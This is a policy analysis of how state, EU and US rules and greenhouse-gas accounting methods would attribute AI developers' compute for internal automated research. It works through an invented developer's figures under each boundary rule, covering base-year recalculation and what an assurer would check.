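All three laws define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly. They use the term when counting revenue. A frontier developer is "large", and has extra duties, if it "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Alphabet's revenue therefore counts towards Google DeepMind's total, but the affiliate rule does not add Alphabet's compute to Google DeepMind's.

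None of the laws sets a percentage for control. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's summary, suggests that affiliates could include major investors. That seems doubtful for Amazon, because its Anthropic shares generally carry no votes. The founders' company is more likely to count as an affiliate because it holds a special voting share, but it would probably add little revenue.

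The affiliate definition could be useful in a compute rule because it covers parents and sister companies as well as subsidiaries, so a developer could not lower its figure by moving its agents to a sister company. But counting all of the affiliates' compute would include too much. If a sister company used 3 million chip-hours for AI research and 60 million to recommend videos, the report should include only the 3 million. A rule can do this by covering only AI research that the developer or any affiliate directs.

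New York and Illinois also define "person" to include a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 itself does not define the term. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a partner continues the training with another 5 × 10^25. The model passes the threshold because the total includes later modifications, but each company could argue that it had not used enough compute to be a frontier developer. In New York or Illinois, a regulator could reply that the two acted in concert and were one person. This definition is the closest the three laws come to adding up the compute of separate companies.

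New York and Illinois will collect some ownership data too. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, but a publicly traded one must list only those who own at least 50 percent. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, it does not have to list Amazon or Google, even though both supply its chips.

New York's original law came closer to counting compute by who paid for it. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The revenue test replaced this definition in March 2026. Under the old test, a developer whose investors supplied free or discounted chips could have stayed below $100 million while training the same models as one that paid full price.

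New York's amended law still offers a way to get a compute figure. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's new AI office, normally every three months, and the office may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to add research compute by regulation, but it would then have to write the attribution rule that the statute lacks. Illinois is better placed to check such figures, because from 2028 it will require annual audits by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. Those audits cover the developer's safety framework and related duties, so the legislature would have to extend them to compute.

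### Who the provider is in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Under the Commission's guidelines, if company A has company B build a model and then markets it, A is the provider. A is also the provider if it uploads its model to a repository that company C hosts. Building or hosting a model for someone else does not make a company its provider, so the rules usually give the same result as counting by use.

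A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. To decide who made a modification, the Commission may consider who controls the model's weights. Control of the weights could also help if two research partners disagreed about which of them directed a training run. It would help less with small experiments, because researchers might not keep the weights.

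The provider rule has a large gap for automated research because it depends on whether a model is placed on the market. A developer might use a model only for its own research and never release it. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. A developer could dispute whether research agents meet either condition. Kwon and Casper point to a further uncertainty, which is that the AI Act exempts research before a model reaches the market but defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use. A compute rule should therefore apply to a developer whether or not it sells the model that does the research.

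The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

### The US plan to count clusters

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on AI development. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) set out separate duties for companies developing powerful models and for anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster. The second group would have reported each cluster's location and total computing power. Reports would also have covered plans for the next six months. The department would have kept the reports confidential.

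In the ordinary sense of those verbs, the investor's vehicle acquired the 10,000-chip cluster and the cloud firm possesses it. The developer that rents it did neither, although it might have had to report its training under the other set of duties. The vehicle and the cloud firm could both have reported the cluster, but the department could have matched their reports by location. The overlap would have done little harm because the figures measured the cluster's capacity, 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and not whether anyone used it for research.

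The rule never took effect. It was based on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the order "now-repealed".

The laws and proposals therefore cover different entities depending on what they measure. Rules about training mostly apply to the company that uses the chips, while the rule about clusters applied to whoever held them.

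| Rule | Operative words | Who has duties for the rented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | "has trained, or initiated the training of" | The developer, if it trains a frontier model there |
| Illinois | "trains, or initiates the training of" | The developer, on the same condition |
| European Union | Develops a model or has it developed, and markets it | The developer, if it markets the model |
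| US proposal, cluster reports | "acquire, develop, or possess" | The investor's vehicle and the cloud firm |

### The argument from analogy

The case for copying emissions rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Emissions and AI compute both arise in facilities that several parties share.
2. Both therefore need a rule that attributes them to companies.
3. Companies and regulators have tested emissions rules on a large scale.
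4. Compute reporting should therefore copy the emissions rules.

The first premise is true, but shared emissions are harder to divide than shared compute. If two tenants share a boiler, the smoke can't be traced to one or the other. Emissions rules therefore often assign a whole facility to one company or split it by percentage. The software that runs a cluster has to track whose job is on which chip, so its records already divide the chip-hours. Compute reporting can use those records, which makes an all-or-nothing rule less necessary.

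The second premise holds only for some uses of the figure. An official who wants to know which developers are automating their research needs to attribute compute to developers. But measuring how much compute a country has would only require one report per cluster, much as the US proposal would have collected, with no attribution to a developer.

The third premise is true of the number of companies, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The studies that found emissions cuts of about 8 percent measured the effect of disclosure and did not compare consolidation approaches. Tomar's study looked at individual facilities, where the choice of company boundary hardly arises. The long experience with emissions reporting is better evidence about what goes wrong, such as companies selling plants that go on polluting. It is a good reason to copy the requirements to disclose the method and recalculate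 earlier years, but a weaker reason to copy the boundary tests.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require the two figures to serve the same purpose, and they do not. Emissions rules are meant to give responsibility to companies that can cut emissions, so it makes sense for a cloud firm to answer for the electricity it buys. A figure for automated research should show how much research AI systems are doing and for whom. The cloud firm may know neither, however much control it has over the building.

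A defender of the analogy could say that it holds at a more general level, because both rules should assign the quantity to the company whose decisions most affect it. This is a good reply, but it is also the argument for the workload test, so it supports counting by use. It gives a legislator a reason to copy how the GHG Protocol chooses a test, but not to copy the words "operational control" unchanged.

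Kwon and Casper argue that current AI rules inherited assumptions from product regulation, including that development ends before deployment begins and that duties start when a product reaches the market. Internal research agents fit neither assumption, which is partly why regulators know so little about them. A compute rule modeled on emissions reporting could similarly inherit the assumption that a facility has one operator.

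### The case for control-based rules

Supporters of control-based rules have three replies, and all of them identify real weaknesses in use-based counting.

Control over compute is recorded in documents that auditors already check, such as leases and invoices, whereas job logs come from the developer alone. As the earlier comparison of a log with an invoice showed, auditors can use these documents to check the log but not to replace it.

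Control-based rules can also cover idle capacity, which use-based counting misses unless the developer reports it separately. The Commerce Department wanted to know which companies had the hardware to develop powerful models, so counting computing jobs would have been the wrong measure.

The last reply is the most serious. Use-based counting relies on the developer to label its jobs honestly, while a control-based total is the same whatever the jobs were for. That total sets only an upper limit on how much research the agents did, but it becomes more useful if the developer has to account for all the compute in it.

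Suppose a developer controls 14.4 million chip-hours in a month. It reports 2 million for automated research, 1 million for other research, 10.4 million for serving customers and 1 million idle. To hide research within that total, it must overstate one of the other amounts. An auditor could compare the customer figure with the tokens the developer billed and the speed of its chips. If those implied about 7.4 million chip-hours, the developer would have to explain the other 3 million, a gap that job labels alone would not reveal. The explanation might be innocent, such as chips kept ready for busy periods or a free service that the developer didn't bill for.

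## One developer's compute under each rule over two years

A developer that has to account for all its compute must start from a total, and the total depends on the boundary rule. An invented developer shows how much it can vary. In year one, its internal automated research uses the following compute, in millions of chip-hours (the unit for every compute figure in this example):

- 100 on chips that it owns and runs
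- 400 on a cluster that it rents as a service from a cloud firm, which also owns 15 percent of the developer
- 200 on chips that it leases from a special-purpose vehicle and runs itself
- 60 at a joint venture that it half owns, where the partner's own research uses another 40. The partner runs the venture, and the developer's consolidated accounts leave it out
- 50 at a subsidiary that it runs and owns 60 percent of

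The table shows what the developer would count as its own.

| Source of compute | Equity share | Financial control (draft) | Operational control | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rented cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 or 400 | 400 |
| Leased chips | 0 or 200 | 0 or 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Joint venture | 50 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Subsidiary | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **180 or 380** | **150 or 350** | **350 or 750** | **810** |

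Under equity share, the developer counts half of the venture's 100 and 60 percent of the subsidiary's 50. Under both equity share and financial control, it adds the leased chips' 200 only if the lease counts as ownership. Under the 2004 text, the financial control totals would rise by 50, to 200 without the leased chips or 400 with them, if the two partners had joint financial control of the venture.

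Operational control gives 350 if the cloud firm counts as the operator of the rented cluster and 750 if the tenant does. The difference, 400, is larger than the highest equity share total. Only use-based counting gives 810, the amount of research the developer's AI systems did. The lowest figure in the table, 150, is less than a fifth of that.

The cloud firm's 15 percent stake does not change the developer's totals. If the cloud firm also used equity share, and the stake gave it significant influence, it would add 15 percent of the developer's 180, or 27, to its own report. Because it owns the rented cluster, it would also report the full 400.

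### Two reports on the rented cluster

The cloud firm and the developer may both have to report. The table shows what could happen if both companies used operational control and each decided for itself who operated the cluster.

| Operator, according to the developer | Operator, according to the cloud firm | Developer reports | Cloud firm reports | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm | Developer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
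| Developer | Developer | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Cloud firm | Cloud firm | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Developer | Cloud firm | 400 | 400 | 800 |

The same errors can occur when the developer and the cloud firm use different approaches. The sum is 0 if the developer uses financial control and the cloud firm counts by use, and 800 if the developer counts by use and the cloud firm counts by ownership. With a sum of 0, an industry total would omit almost half of the developer's automated research.

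### A new contract in year two

At the start of year two, the developer and the cloud firm rewrite their contract as a lease, which goes on the developer's balance sheet. Nothing else changes, so the agents run the same amount of research on the same chips. The first two rows of the table assume that leases count.

| Rule | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 380 | 780 |
| Financial control | 350 | 750 |
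| Operational control, cloud firm as operator | 350 | 350 |
| Operational control, tenant as operator | 750 | 750 |
| Use | 810 | 810 |

Financial control shows a rise of 114 percent, which someone watching for automation could take for a sudden acceleration.

The third row could change too. In July 2026, GHG Protocol put two standardised lease rules, Options A and B, to its working group. Both would apply whichever consolidation approach a company had chosen. Under either, the developer would count the newly leased cluster in year two, and its figure would rise from 350 to 750 even if the cloud firm still operated the cluster.

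### Recalculating the base year

The GHG Protocol deals with such jumps by requiring companies to recalculate their base-year emissions. The 2004 text requires this for mergers, acquisitions, divestments, outsourcing, activities brought in-house, changes of method and errors, if they significantly affect base-year emissions.

In WBCSD's example of an acquisition, a fictional company, Gamma, emits 50 tonnes in its base year and later buys a plant that emitted 15 tonnes in that year, so it raises its base-year figure to 65. In the example of a divestment, another company, Beta, emits 75 tonnes from three units in its base year. It then sells a unit that emitted 25 of those tonnes, which lowers its base-year figure to 50. Beta emits 60 tonnes in year three, so emissions from the units it kept have risen by 10. Without the adjustment, Beta's emissions would appear to have fallen by 15.

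A company doesn't recalculate its base-year emissions for organic growth, such as higher output at its own plants, because that growth adds emissions to the atmosphere. It also doesn't recalculate them for a plant that did not exist in the base year.

If year one is the developer's base year, recalculating would raise that year's financial control figure from 350 to 750 and remove the false jump. Recalculating also works when some of the growth is real. Suppose the agents had used another 100 on the rented cluster in year two. Without recalculation, the financial control figure would rise 143 percent, from 350 to 850. Measured from the recalculated 750, it would rise 13 percent, close to the 12 percent rise under use-based counting (from 810 to 910).

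The developer might not have to recalculate, however, because there is an exception for activities that a company already reports as indirect. In year one, it would usually list the cloud service in scope 3, so scopes 1 and 2 would total 350 and scope 3 would include the other 400. The total for all three scopes would not change when the contract changed, but the total for scopes 1 and 2 would still rise from 350 to 750. The exception doesn't apply if the company tracks each scope against its own base year.

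GHG Protocol may close this gap. In August 2026, 19 of 36 working group members wanted to require companies to recalculate base-year emissions when emissions shift between scopes, and 11 wanted to recommend it, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026). Three opposed the change and three abstained. One member warned that recalculation can add considerably to the cost of assurance. Another said that under IFRS guidance, companies should not restate earlier emissions because of structural changes. Following that guidance would leave the developer's 350 in place.

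Some members worried that a company might lack the data to separate one activity from the rest of its base year. A factory with a single fuel bill would have this problem, but it should be minor for the developer, which can re-sort the same job logs under the new boundary.

### Small changes, mid-year changes and missing records

The 2004 text lets each company set its own threshold for a significant change. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #6* (2026) reports that 16 of 18 members of the subgroup on this topic supported recommending a maximum threshold of 5 percent for scopes 1 and 2.

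The five percent threshold on the developer's 350 is 17.5. If the developer moved the rented cluster to a lease in 25 steps of 16, each step would be below the threshold, but together they would more than double the figure. The 2004 text therefore tells companies to consider the cumulative effect of small changes. GHG Protocol staff acknowledged in August that the new draft may need to make this clearer.

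A proposal to apply the threshold separately to each scope could cause a different error. Suppose the developer's scope 3 is 10,000 because it includes inference on partners' platforms. Moving the 400 out of scope 3 changes that scope by 4 percent but more than doubles scopes 1 and 2. If the developer recalculated only the scopes that passed the threshold, its base year would count the 400 twice, in scope 3 and in its new scope. A member raised this kind of inconsistency in August. Even so, 17 of 36 members supported the proposal as a requirement and 9 as a recommendation, while 7 opposed it. A compute rule should require developers to remove chip-hours from one scope whenever they add them to another.

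Timing can also distort the trend. If the contract changed on 1 July and the agents worked at a steady rate, financial control would give 350 in year one, 550 in year two and 750 in year three, which looks like two years of growth. Under the 2004 text, companies avoid this by recalculating for the whole year, in both the base year and the current one. In March 2026, a member of the subgroup pointed out that a full year's data are usually unavailable in the year a business is acquired (GHG Protocol (2026)). The 2004 text allows the company to wait until the following year to recalculate.

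If the old data never existed, a company may estimate it. The working draft's method is to measure a recent year well and scale back to the base year using a proxy such as revenue. This could be badly wrong for automated research. Suppose the developer buys a company whose agents used 50 in the latest year and whose revenue had grown by 25 percent since the base year, which gives a base-year estimate of 40. Automated research can grow many times over within months, as Claude's share of Anthropic's research did in 2026, so the true figure could easily be 2, and the estimate would hide nearly all of the growth. It would be better to leave the gap and disclose it in every report. The 2004 text also allows this when a company gets better data that it can't apply to earlier years.

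### When an acquisition is real growth

WBCSD justifies recalculation by arguing that a structural change only moves emissions from one company to another. If Gamma buys a plant, the purchase itself adds no emissions to the atmosphere. This reasoning is weaker for compute, because it may matter a great deal which developer has the research agents.

Suppose the developer buys out its partner in the joint venture at the start of year two and uses all of the venture's 100 for its own research. Its use-based figure rises from 810 to 850. Adding the partner's 40 to year one would bring that year to 850 as well and accurately show no growth, because the two companies together did no more automated research than before. The original comparison is also accurate, because more of that research now belongs to a single developer.

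A regulator worried about one company pulling ahead would need the original figures. The 2004 text encourages but does not require companies to publish them alongside the recalculated ones. A compute rule should require both sets, with a sentence on what caused the difference.

If the developer sold its stake in the subsidiary but the subsidiary kept doing the same research for it under contract, the developer's financial control figure would fall by 50 in both years after recalculation. Its use-based figure would stay at 810 because the developer would still direct the work.

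### What an assurer would test

A developer can measure every job correctly and still leave out a whole cluster, so the boundary needs its own checks. An assurer can start with the explicit requirements of the 2004 text. According to the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2025), a public report must outline the boundaries, name the consolidation approach, list specific exclusions, and give context for any change that triggers a recalculation.

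The assurer should first check that the list of entities and contracts is complete. WBCSD warns that this can be hard to show under operational control, because there may be no list of financial assets to match against the operations a company reports. The assurer should therefore build a list from other records, such as payments to suppliers, leases in the accounts and the register of subsidiaries. Payment records would not show compute that the cloud firm supplied as credits in return for shares, so the assurer should also read the investment agreements. Every entry on the assurer's list should either appear in the developer's report or have a stated reason for its absence.

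The assurer would then check how each entry is classified. For the rewritten cloud contract, the assurer would check whether the cloud firm had really given up the right to swap the chips, since otherwise the contract might still be a service. For the joint venture, the assurer would read the partners' agreement to see who controls the venture's finances and who sets its operating policies. In year two, the assurer would also test the developer's recalculation policy. Under the 2004 text, the verifier is responsible for confirming that a company has followed its own threshold.

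The assurer would then ask the suppliers what they provided and which company they regard as the operator. Their answers to the second question would reveal cases where neither company or both reported the rented cluster's 400, making the total 0 or 800. The venture partner could confirm that its 40 and the developer's 60 make up the venture's 100. The assurer would check the job logs separately to see whether the 400 on the rented cluster was automated research.

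WBCSD's rule of thumb is that an error is materially misleading if it exceeds 5 percent of the total. Five percent of 810 is 40.5, so leaving out either the subsidiary or the venture would be a material error under use-based counting. A smaller error can also be material if it affects whether a company meets a target. If automated research were capped at 820 and the developer reported 810 when the true figure was 826, the error would be about 2 percent but would hide a breach.

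### The screening comparison

The last check is the draft's comparison of financial and operational control, which GHG Protocol calls a screening assessment. The table shows this comparison for the example, with the tenant as operator and leases counted, and includes an added column for compute use.

| Source of compute | Financial control, year one | Financial control, year two | Operational control, both years | Use, both years |
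|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rented cluster | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Leased chips | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Joint venture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Subsidiary | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **350** | **750** | **750** | **810** |

In year one, comparing the two control figures reveals the rented cluster, which accounts for the whole difference of 400. In year two the figures are equal, but both omit the developer's 60 at the venture. Comparing them can't reveal compute that the developer uses in an operation it doesn't control, so a compute rule would also need the last column.

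In July 2026, 31 of 38 working group members backed this comparison, with four opposed and three abstaining, but only for companies that depart from GHG Protocol's preferred approach. A developer that used financial control and judged the second layer of reporting irrelevant could argue that it had not departed from that approach. It could then publish 350 in year one without the comparison that would have shown the other 400.

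### Whether readers learn that anyone checked

The working group has been much less united on assurance. In June 2026, 17 of 36 members wanted the new standard not to address assurance, 16 opposed leaving it out and 3 abstained (GHG Protocol). Members who wanted to omit it argued that other bodies already have well-established assurance standards and that assurance goes beyond accounting. Opponents thought good accounting rules were not enough to make the results credible. In July, a member added that regulators increasingly require assurance, so omitting it could leave the GHG Protocol behind.

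The July poll covered a narrower question, whether companies should disclose that they had obtained assurance. Of 40 members, 25 wanted a provision on this, with 11 favoring a requirement, 11 a recommendation and 3 an option. The other 15 wanted no provision, which was the most common single answer (GHG Protocol). Asked about a provision on explaining why a company had not obtained assurance, 32 of 39 members opposed it.

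One member asked whether a company could keep an unfavourable opinion to itself. The staff said this might be possible in voluntary reporting. The invented developer's assurer might object to leaving out the rented cluster, and the developer could still publish 350 without mentioning the objection. A compute rule should require the assurer's full opinion to go to the regulator with the figure, including the level of assurance and any disagreement about the boundary.

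The assurer would also need more specific instructions than emissions assurers now get. In June, a member said that ISSA 5000, a general standard for assuring sustainability reports, is less detailed than the greenhouse gas standard that preceded it. Neither was written for compute, so the rule would have to list the contracts, supplier confirmations and logs that an assurer must examine.
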